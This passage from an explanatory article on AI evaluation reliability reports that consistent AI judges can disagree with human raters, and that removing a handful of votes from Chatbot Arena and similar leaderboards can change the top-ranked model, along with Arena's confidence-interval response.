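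*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an extreme example. Two small, older models each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times. One gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers and the other on 92.3%, but their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average score from nine people. The more consistent model scored answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 points for the other. The nine people agreed unusually well (an average correlation of 0.967), so noise in the human scores can't explain the mismatch.

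### How few votes can change a public ranking

Arena and similar sites rank systems by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top system. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two systems, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

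| Ranking | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by a version of GPT-4 to systems ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them put that version in first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Under Bradley–Terry, if a system has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pushes it up. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people who cast such votes may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

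Two votes could decide first place only because the two leading systems had almost equal scores. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never have changed the leader. The result shows that the difference between first and second place can mean very little, but it doesn't suggest that a system near the bottom might belong at the top.

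Arena does not seem to have answered this study directly, but its replies to related concerns rely on confidence intervals. A different critique had found that identical copies of a model could receive different scores. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the company's earlier name, LMArena, argued that scores such as 1069 and 1054 had overlapping intervals, so the difference was within the expected noise. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a range of possible ranks for each system. If a system's interval overlaps with those of three others and no system is clearly better, its range runs from first to fourth.

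Showing a range handles near-ties well but doesn't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues found cases where the intervals identified a single leader, but removing a small share of votes still ended its sole lead. Confidence intervals estimate how much scores would vary if similar users voted again, so they cannot correct for votes that are careless in a consistent way.

Any two votes matter less as more are collected, and Arena had collected over 82 million across all its rankings by June 2026. However, if two systems' scores stayed equally close as votes accumulated, roughly the same share of votes would still be enough to swap their ranks. Huang and colleagues instead recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that separate systems better, and checking the quality of votes. MT-bench's ranking was harder to overturn, perhaps because it has carefully designed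 questions and expert raters, although it also compared only six systems.
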